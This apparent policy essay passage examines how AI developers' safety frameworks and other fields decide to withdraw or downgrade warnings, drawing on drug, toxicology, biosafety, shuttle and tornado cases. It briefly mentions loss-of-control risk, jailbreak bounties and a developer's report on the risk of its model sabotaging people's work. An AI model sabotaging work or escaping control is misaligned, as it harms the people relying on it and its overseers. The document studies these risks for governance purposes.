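Listing the risk has at least led to tests. Google DeepMind (2026) described a method in which researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to material without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering, then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. The company records both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The second measure matters for ordinary users, who may never ask a chatbot to manipulate anyone but could still encounter one that does.

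The European Union also included manipulation, after some hesitation. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of its code for AI companies because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published that July, has four "specified" risks that companies following it must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

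The Code names democracy among the things it is meant to protect, so damage to an election counts as harm even if nobody dies. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully. Doubt about whether a harm would be severe is therefore a reason to keep assessing it under the Code, but a reason to leave it out under OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI therefore now treats persuasion differently in two frameworks. Persuasion remains outside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the company's duties under the Code and Californian law, brings persuasion back as "harmful manipulation". This did not require any change in how persuasive the models were. The second framework also has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths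 or $1 billion in losses.

Manipulation's return has had a limited effect, though. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks and divides each into tiers that affect what safeguards a model needs. It has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. A risk can be on a company's list even if no test result would oblige the company to act, so a comparison of frameworks should cover what happens when a model scores badly.

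These organisations could accept the same findings about persuasion and still disagree about whether a harm has to kill people to count, whether slow harms belong in the same document as sudden ones, and whether to look for them before or after release. More experiments on persuasion won't settle those questions. Anyone who removes a scenario should record whether the reason was evidence or scope, since a new trial can overturn a decision based on evidence but usually not one based on scope.

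### Safeguards against a risk nobody could rule out

Anthropic increased its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. It had not established that the model could seriously help people with basic training make such weapons, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and tighter security around the model's weights.

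The decision followed from a rule that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, the company now had to make "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each danger threshold, so doubt counted in favour of the safeguards. If the rule had required proof that novices could succeed with the model's help, Anthropic would probably have delayed the safeguards. The Active Site trial that summer found no clear effect, so it would not have provided that proof.

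Anthropic did not drop the safeguards after that null result either, and its July 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve them. This is consistent with the trial, which could not exclude a doubling of novices' success rate. Excluding a doubling requires a confidence interval for the ratio of success rates whose upper end is below 2. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, that takes about 230 people in each group, three times as many as Active Site had. About 15 people in each group would then succeed, and the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.0.

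OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and it calls for safeguards even during development.

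This way of assigning the burden of proof has a weakness, because many of the tests can rule out a danger but can't establish one. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology will not guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous, because the novice still has to do the work. As models improve, they stop getting low scores, and companies lose their easiest way of ruling out a danger.

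Anthropic has faced this problem with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026, the company reported that ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work, so that less would depend on that conclusion.

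A company that requires itself to rule out a risk must also specify the smallest effect that matters, because no trial can exclude every possible benefit from AI, however small. Without that threshold, the company could never meet its own standard, and the safeguards would stay forever. That might be tolerable for biological weapons, because the possible harm is so large. For the phishing safeguard in the earlier example, it would force a company to keep paying more than the safeguard was worth. The developer should have to prove safety when the possible harm is very large compared with the cost of the safeguard, and the case for that rule weakens as the two get closer.

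### What the rules say about removing a risk

As of December 2026, the latest versions of the main frameworks appear to be OpenAI's two documents, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Anthropic's version 3.4. The table compares their rules for removing or downgrading a risk with those in the EU's Code.

| Framework | Evidence required | Who decides | Are reasons published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tracked risks must meet five criteria, with no standard of proof | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide and a board committee oversees | Yes, for the 2025 changes |
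| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No standard for removal | Senior staff propose, the legal team runs the process and two boards oversee | Yes, within 30 days of a material change |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | No standard for removal | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes | A short list of changes, with few reasons |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No standard for removal | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves | A public changelog, usually with reasons |
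| European Union, Code of Practice (July 2025) | Companies cannot remove the four specified risks | The company, which must show its full framework to the EU's AI Office | The changelog must explain how and why |

None of the frameworks specifies how strong the evidence must be before a company removes a risk. OpenAI's five criteria come closest, because a risk that stops meeting one of them no longer qualifies. But a null result would rarely be enough to disqualify a risk. The "plausible" criterion requires only a possible causal path, and the Active Site trial left that path open. The "measurable" criterion fits oddly with the others, since a risk can fail it just because nobody has invented a good test. OpenAI's Research Categories partly solve this by providing a separate place for such risks.

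The rules are better at catching risks that a company has underestimated than ones it has overestimated. The Code calls for a review every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. Its examples of such reasons include serious incidents, near misses, weaker safeguards and changed capabilities, but not a strong trial that failed to find an expected effect. Google DeepMind also reviews its framework at least once a year and could consider null results then, but nothing obliges it to explain why it kept a scenario on the list after one.

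Anthropic has the clearest approval rule. Its board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind is the vaguest about who must approve decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the company's framework does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

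A published reason is only useful if it explains the decision. Anthropic's July 2026 changelog does this well for its threshold on automated AI research. The company decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Its reason was that the threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. This narrows the scenario, and a critic who thinks hidden acceleration is dangerous can see which step to dispute. By contrast, Google DeepMind merged its misalignment category with the one on AI research in version 3.1, but its list of changes includes no reason.

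Companies have more detailed rules for lowering safeguards in response to competitors. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can take rival models into account when judging whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals, and the report must still acknowledge risks that are large in absolute terms.

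In these cases the threat model has not failed, and the danger may well have grown. The changelog should list these reasons separately from evidence that the threat was overestimated. Otherwise, later readers may take weaker safeguards as a sign that the danger has passed.

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 shows how large such a change can be. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI concluded that admitting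 such limits is better than leaving in place promises a company won't keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

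## How other fields have withdrawn warnings

Biologists, drug regulators and toxicologists have all had to decide how much evidence it takes to withdraw a warning, which the AI companies' frameworks don't specify. Three of their decisions have held up well. NASA made a similar decision about the Space Shuttle on much weaker evidence, and seven astronauts died.

### Recombinant DNA: rules with a way to change them

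Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy them. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that a gene from a tumour virus could turn *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, into an infectious cause of cancer. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions.

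The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued strict rules in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of laboratory. The lowest resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, and in the highest, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The rules also required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and banned other experiments.

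The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research had no procedure for revising them. Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. They also made the danger harder to measure, because they restricted the experiments that could have measured it.

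Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned to put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and test whether the bacteria infected mice. Opponents sued in 1977 to stop the experiment at Fort Detrick in Maryland, but lost in *Mack v. Califano* (1978).

Mice given the living bacteria did not become infected. This result is meaningful because the method could detect an infection, as *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) showed. A thousandth of a microgram of the viral DNA, or even less, infected mice when injected, although mice that ate whole micrograms of it stayed uninfected. European scientists ran a parallel test on mouse cells. According to the history *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, none of their recombinant molecules was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were significantly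 less so.

The NIH had relaxed its rules in December 1978, before either team published, relying mainly on expert judgement. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists had agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting DNA could not make it a pathogen. Virologists who met in England in January 1978 concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself.

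Expert agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment, especially when many of the experts want to do the restricted research. The European committee had designed its own test partly in the hope of reducing regulation. The NIH made up for some of this weakness by opening the decision to outsiders. In July 1978 it published its proposed changes, explained why it had chosen them and rejected other suggestions, and mailed the document to more than 2,500 people. It received 170 responses, and the government held a public hearing before the new rules came out. The new rules lowered the precautions for most experiments and exempted the safest.

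The new rules also let anyone propose a further change, and they allowed for their own abolition. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, where a committee that now included non-scientists voted on it. The NIH then published a final decision. Talbot reports that the NIH amended the rules about every three months from then until August 1982. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, a former committee member, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most.

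An article in Grist argues that a proper worst-case test would have used bacteria likely to thrive. This is a good objection to citing the mouse experiments as proof that all gene-splicing is safe. It matters less for the NIH's decision, which eased the rules for the K-12 strain in particular, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

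### Varenicline: a trial built to test the warning

Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, after reports that some patients had become hostile, depressed or suicidal. The reports could not show that the drug was responsible, because some people who quit smoking have these problems without taking any drug. The FDA therefore required Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made a similar drug, Zyban, to run a large trial with comparison groups.

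The trial, known as EAGLES, enrolled 8,144 smokers at 140 centres in 16 countries. Researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, Zyban, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. Neither patients nor researchers knew who was taking what. Half the patients had a history of psychiatric illness, so the trial included the people for whom the warning mattered most. The FDA (2016) published the share of each group that had a significant psychiatric side effect.

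| | Varenicline | Zyban | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric history | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Among people without a psychiatric history, those on varenicline did slightly better than those on placebo. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from -2.6 to 0.6 percentage points, so the drug is unlikely to harm more than about one extra person in 170. For people with a psychiatric history, the interval runs from about zero to 5.4 points, which is compatible with anything from no effect to harm to one extra person in 20.

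The FDA's decision reflected both results. After consulting outside experts, it removed the boxed warning in December 2016 but kept an ordinary warning on the label, updated with the trial's findings. Patients still receive a guide to the risks, and the FDA still tells them to stop taking the drug and call a doctor if their mood or behaviour changes. Perrone (2016) reports in *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban* that European regulators had already dropped their warning.

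In the terms used for AI frameworks, this was a downgrade. The decision also took the drug's benefits into account. Among patients without a psychiatric history, 25% of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 11% of those on the placebo. A warning that scared smokers away from the drug could therefore have led to more deaths.

EAGLES was too small to rule out very rare harms. If varenicline caused a suicide in one patient in 10,000, there would be only an 18% chance of even one such suicide in a trial with about 2,000 people taking it. The FDA continues to collect reports from doctors and patients, which is how it first found the problem.

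### Saccharin: a link that did not hold in people

The US government added saccharin, an artificial sweetener, to its list of suspected carcinogens in 1981 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists later came to doubt that the result applied to people, although nobody showed that the experiments were wrong.

At high doses, saccharin helps crystals form in rats' urine. The crystals damage the bladder lining, and tumours can develop as the cells grow back. According to California's environmental health agency, OEHHA, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) concluded in 1999 that this mechanism was not relevant to humans, whose urine has a different composition. IARC reclassified saccharin as "not classifiable", meaning that the evidence did not settle whether it causes cancer in people.

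The National Toxicology Program, which keeps the US list of carcinogens, had begun its own review in 1997. That October its scientific advisers voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list, according to Oncology News International's *Panel Says to Keep Saccharin an ‘Anticipated’ Carcinogen*. The programme removed it anyway in May 2000 because the rat tests did not apply to humans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. Congress had ordered the list in 1978, but this was the first edition to drop any substance, according to CancerNetwork's *New Report Lists 218 Known or Likely Human Carcinogens*.

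The decision to delist saccharin was the most finely balanced of the three withdrawals. Michael Jacobson, director of the consumer group CSPI, called it a serious mistake. In *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, he cited animal studies that found cancer in other organs, including the lungs and ovaries, and a human study that found a correlation with bladder cancer. He was right that explaining the bladder tumours in rats did not account for tumours in other organs. An argument about mechanism rebuts only the evidence that depends on that mechanism, so the other evidence has to be addressed separately.

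Other authorities had copied the listing into their own rules and took longer to remove it. Congress ended the warning labels on food later in 2000, and California took saccharin off its list in April 2001. The Environmental Protection Agency classified saccharin as hazardous waste until December 2010, seven years after a group of food companies asked the agency to reconsider, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010). The same could happen with AI. Most companies' biological thresholds are variations on one scenario, so if a strong test ever discredits that scenario, somebody will have to correct each threshold.

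### Columbia: a downgrade that relied on luck

Insulating foam covered the Space Shuttle's large fuel tank. NASA's original rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, because a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield. Yet debris hit the shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, and engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight since.

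As shuttles damaged by foam kept landing safely, NASA's staff stopped treating foam strikes as a threat to the crew and began to call them a "turnaround" issue, meaning that they lengthened repairs between flights. They also called the strikes "in-family", or within past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this process the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people coming to accept events that their own rules do not allow.

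NASA had a serious warning in 1988, when debris from a booster rocket knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed the metal beneath to the heat of re-entry. A thick aluminium plate happened to be at that spot. The mission's commander told the board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off a ramp on the left side of a space shuttle's external tank and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted to classify this as an anomaly, which would have required somebody to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a study, then let its deadline slip until after two more flights, including Columbia's last.

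At a review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which the ramp was known to have lost foam. By the rule of three, 112 safe flights suggest that the risk per flight is below about 2.7%. But on most of those flights, no big piece of foam came off the ramp. That was known to have happened on only three, and three safe landings are compatible with a risk as high as 63% each time a big piece comes off.

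The manager also claimed that the tank's design had not changed over the previous 60 flights, which was false. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam, but it left out three earlier losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose any. The board found that the left ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about one in ten. Two of those losses had gone unnoticed until the board asked NASA to look.

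Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Managers declined to have the crew inspect the shuttle or to request pictures of it in orbit. During re-entry, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart.

### Why three decisions were sound and one was not

The three sound withdrawals rested on evidence about the feared harm or the link that led to it. All the patients in the varenicline group took varenicline, and the mice received the feared bacteria. NASA, however, counted flights on which the ramp had lost no foam as evidence that losing foam was safe. AI companies could make the same mistake by citing millions of harmless conversations as evidence that a model would not help a terrorist, when hardly any users had tried to build a weapon.

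Explanations also matter in deciding whether to withdraw a warning. Toxicologists could explain why a rat's bladder reacts differently from a person's, but NASA could not explain why the left ramp shed foam when the right one apparently did not. The board's tests later cast doubt on NASA's main theory of why foam came off at all. Without an explanation, NASA had no good reason to expect the next foam strike to resemble the earlier ones.

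The EAGLES trial could have confirmed the warning, and the FDA would then have had to keep it. At NASA, probably nothing short of losing a shuttle would have restored foam to the list of dangers. Managers considered the near-disaster of 1988 resolved once an improved material was available for the booster, and they cited safe landings as proof of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman had criticised this reasoning after the Challenger accident, pointing out that the rocket's seals were never designed to erode, so erosion was a sign of trouble even on flights that landed safely.

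The sound decisions also received more outside scrutiny. The FDA reviewed the companies' data itself, and the NIH had to answer its critics in public. The board found that NASA had no independent safety programme (PBS, 2003). The people who judged the foam were also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that anyone judging the caution of 1975 should ignore the fact that none of the imagined hazards later appeared. A decision to relax precautions should likewise be judged without regard to whether harm followed. By that standard, NASA's decision would have been bad even if Columbia had landed safely, because its errors could have been found in October 2002.

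### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Varenicline sold today is the same drug that patients took in EAGLES, but companies released newer chatbots before the Active Site trial had finished. The FDA removed its varenicline warning seven years after adding it. An AI evaluator who took that long would be reporting on models that few people still used.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can matter. In the earlier example, a strong null result lowered the probability of a large uplift from 50% to 6%. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a new model differs so much from the old one that the trial says nothing about it, in which case the estimate should return to 50%. The overall probability is then

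0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 15%

If the chance of such a difference is one in two, the probability is 28%. That is above the 20% threshold at which the phishing safeguard in the same example was worth its cost, so a company that had rightly dropped it would need to restore it, even though no one had run a new trial. For a drug, the chance that the product has changed this much is close to zero.

Some findings about AI should last longer because they depend less on the model. Voters who ignore a campaign's texts will probably ignore better-written ones too. The finding that personal data adds little to persuasion comes from tests of 19 models, so it is more likely to hold for a new model than a finding from just one. The saccharin decision lasted partly because it depended on the human body. Someone who retires an AI threat model should therefore record whether the failed link depends on what the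 AI can do or on how people behave, and set a much earlier expiry date if it depends on what the AI can do.

Drugs also have no intentions, and nobody taking varenicline was trying to make it cause harm. The patients in EAGLES were reasonably similar to the people who would later take the drug, so their average result was informative, but the average result for ordinary students may not indicate much about the most capable person who might attempt an attack. EAGLES also counted the final harm, while AI researchers have to stop at a harmless virus or a written plan and infer the rest.

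Recombinant DNA is the closest of the four cases to AI. It was a general technique with many uses, the science moved quickly, and the NIH had to write rules before anyone had measured the danger. But scientists could tie the relaxed rules to K-12, a strain that laboratories around the world already used and understood. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model with published weights, which stay the same after release. However, users can train the model further or connect it to new tools, and a test of the original would not cover the modified system.

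The NIH's method of revision would transfer to AI better than its findings. A company could let outsiders propose changes to its list of risks, answer the proposals in public and revise the list every three months. Before relying on an old test, it should have to list what has changed since, including the model, its tools, its price and the people who use it. NASA's managers accepted without checking a claim that nothing had changed, and for an AI system that claim will almost always be wrong.

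## Incentives that keep a failed scenario alive or retire a live one

NASA's managers had a launch schedule to keep when they decided that foam strikes on the shuttle were not dangerous. People who study AI risks, sell protection against them or build the models also have careers, budgets and deadlines that depend on which threat scenarios are kept. These pressures can lead them to keep a scenario after the evidence counts against it, or to retire one too early, even if they are all honest.

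### Deepfake research after the predicted disaster

Deepfake detection research seems to have kept its original threat model long after other harms overtook it. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, collected 438 papers published between 2017 and 2025 and sorted them by threat. The table covers 389 of them and omits 49 that addressed no particular threat, such as surveys and work on watermarks.

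| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped or talking-head videos of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images of private people, made by their peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes that spread through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes in live calls | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the voice papers tested recordings, so their results are little help to someone deciding during a phone call whether the caller is really their daughter.

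Raza argues that the harms grew fastest in the areas that had the least research. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. That year an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Scam calls that imitate a relative's voice are more common than fraud of that kind.

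Raza gives three reasons why researchers did not change direction. The first is that they inherited their benchmarks, the standard datasets they use to test detectors. A researcher who uses a well-known set of face-swapped videos can compare the results with dozens of earlier papers, and reviewers know how to judge them. Someone who builds a new dataset of scam calls has to justify it from scratch. None of the 13 benchmarks Raza examined covers sexual images made by peers or fakes in live calls.

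The second reason is that researchers can't share the data they would need. Nobody can publish a collection of real victims' intimate images, and researchers can't collect AI-generated child abuse material at all. Phone companies and the police hold recordings of scam calls. The third reason is that striking cases get attention. One fake video of a head of state can lead to international news coverage, hearings and new funding, while thousands of scam calls get a line in an annual report.

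These explanations are plausible, but Raza did not test them, for example by asking researchers why they chose their topics. The voice papers fit the first explanation fairly well, because voice researchers have had their own benchmark series and have written 111 papers. They fit the second equally well, because ordinary speech is easy to share.

### How far to trust the counts

Raza sorted the papers with a program that searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and did not check a sample by hand. When categories tied, the program chose the less common one, which worked against Raza's thesis. Raza also estimates that the public-figure category's share would still be about half even if every doubtful classification had wrongly favoured it.

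That check does not cover mistakes in the categories. Raza places ten of the 13 benchmarks in the public-figure category but describes only two as showing public figures or celebrities. Three use actors, and the descriptions of the other five mention only faces. A paper that uses these datasets may be about face-swapping in general rather than politicians. The counts are therefore better evidence that researchers concentrated on recorded videos of faces than that they were all preparing for an election disaster.

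A good face-swap detector might also help a teenager whose classmates have put her face on a pornographic video. But Raza found no paper that trained a detector on the standard face datasets and then tested it on intimate images, live calls or private messages. Detectors trained on one face dataset usually did much worse even on another face dataset.

The near-empty categories may also reflect where Raza looked. The search found few papers from conferences on computer security and on how people use technology, where researchers are more likely to publish work on intimate images. The figures on harm also have gaps, because the Internet Watch Foundation counts AI-generated abuse videos regardless of who made them. Its total therefore does not measure abuse by peers, and some of the increase could come from finding more of the videos that already existed.

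The number of papers on a harm is also hard to compare with the number of victims, because a harm that affects more people does not necessarily need more papers. Better laws, faster removal by platforms and support for victims may do more against sexual deepfakes than a better detector. Raza accepts that such measures matter but replies that AI has made these harms much more common.

The study still makes a good case for shifting some effort. Raza wants political deepfakes to get some of the research, but no longer most of it, and accepts that the 2028 elections could differ from those of 2024. This amounts to downgrading the scenario, which could free researchers to work on another that almost nobody studies.

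### Who gains from keeping a scenario

Researchers and evaluators gain when a risk they study stays prominent, because funders pay for work on risks that seem important. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that asks for donations on its website. Campaigners have a similar incentive. Oren Etzioni, who criticised OpenAI for downgrading persuasion as a risk, had founded an organisation to fight AI-manipulated content. That organisation may have stood to gain from his objection, but later experiments support it.

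Vendors can profit from fear of their own products as well as from selling defences against a threat. For example, critics who repeated Cambridge Analytica's exaggerated claims about its powers made its product sound more effective than it was.

AI developers may also benefit from looking dangerous, because a model that could cause a catastrophe must be very capable. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The decision drew a lot of publicity, and some researchers accused the company of hype. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. We can't infer OpenAI's motive from the publicity, and releasing the model in stages was a reasonable way to look for misuse.

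### Who gains from dropping one

Retiring a scenario saves the same developers time and money, because they can stop testing for it and release models sooner. Users also benefit when filters for that scenario stop blocking their legitimate questions.

A developer can also make a risk look more settled than it is without removing it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

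The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. The comparison does not establish why the wording differed, but anyone deciding whether to downgrade the risk of AI automating AI research would have needed the private version.

Developers have reasons both to exaggerate a danger and to play it down, so we can't decide which way to correct a claim just because a developer made it. It helps more to ask whether the person would have made the same claim if it were false. If so, the claim is weak evidence. Active Site exists to measure what AI can do in biology, and it still published a main result in which the AI group did slightly worse, so it is hard to argue that the trial was designed to frighten people. SecureBio's researchers later helped to show that the null result was less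 reassuring than it seemed, a conclusion that suited a biosecurity organisation better. Readers don't have to take that conclusion on trust, because the reanalysis gives the number of participants who used the wrong pieces of DNA.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

People who want to retire failed scenarios often say that false alarms are dangerous because the public will ignore the next warning. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings. In 2008, three-quarters of those issued by the US National Weather Service were false alarms.

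After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the meteorologist Mike Smith argued that sirens had sounded so often that residents "were unwittingly being trained to NOT act when the sirens sounded" (quoted in Schneier, 2012, *The Problem of False Alarms*). One disaster can't establish this, since we don't know how the same residents would have behaved after fewer alarms.

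Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect by comparing parts of the United States. They found that between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false than similar tornadoes did elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

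Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard a warning. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the statistics did not capture, such as how many residents have somewhere safe to go.

Later researchers surveyed people directly, with mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although their impression of how often warnings were false did not match the actual rate. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Survey answers can be unreliable, because people may misremember what they did or overstate how careful they would be.

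These studies suggest that false alarms can lead to more deaths, but the effect is less certain than Simmons and Sutter's figures imply. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that after forecasters adopted "a higher threshold for warning", they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit. He and Sutter had found in their study that false alarms and shorter notice mattered about equally, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by accepting more of one to reduce the other.

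The findings apply only loosely to AI. People in tornado country hear many warnings and learn within an hour whether each one was right. Warnings about AI are rarer, and most people never find out whether they were right. The audience is also different, since the people who act on AI warnings are mainly company boards, officials and researchers, who can read the evidence before deciding.

The record so far does not suggest that failed warnings cause much complacency. The alarms about GPT-2 and LLaMA had come to little, yet most AI researchers in the survey that Simon and Altay cited were still seriously concerned about AI and false information. This is weak evidence, because better models had given them a new reason to worry. A more informative experiment would remind some officials of failed AI warnings, then show everyone the same well-supported new one and compare how much each group would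 spend in response.

A warning may have been right to give even if it does not come true. If a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, sheltering is sensible even though it usually proves unnecessary. Someone who gives an AI scenario a 10% chance should publish that number, because readers can then tell an unlucky forecast from a careless one. The wasted effort Raza documents is a stronger reason to retire failed scenarios than the risk of public fatigue.

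### Predictions, joint studies and published reasons

Registering a prediction before a test prevents people from choosing the result they like best. A trial the size of Active Site's would miss a large uplift about 6% of the time. If a company secretly ran five such trials, it would have about a 27% chance of getting at least one null result to publish, even if the uplift were real. A reader who had put the probability of a large uplift at 50% should lower it only to 21% after seeing that one result, not to the 6% that a single registered trial would justify. Someone could also run twenty trials and, if AI gave no uplift, have about a 46% chance of getting at least one that seemed to show it.

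Evidence from psychology suggests that this problem is large. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers they examined, but in only 44% of the registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Some of the gap may be because researchers use registered reports for more doubtful ideas. Registration also can't settle what a result means. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome but not the smallest effect that would matter, so people who accept their numbers still disagree about the risk.

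Another remedy is for opponents to design a study together and agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something like this in 2023, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups had hardly moved closer after eight weeks of discussion, when the worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They identified findings expected by 2030 that would matter to both sides, but those accounted for only a small part of the disagreement. A narrower question, such as whether chatbots help novices grow cells, should suit the method better because a trial can answer it within months.

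Published reasons let outsiders find mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. But published reasons can be incomplete, as they were in the two versions of the August report, and an outsider who sees only the public version can't tell when they are.

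### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have begun to let outsiders see more of their private evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

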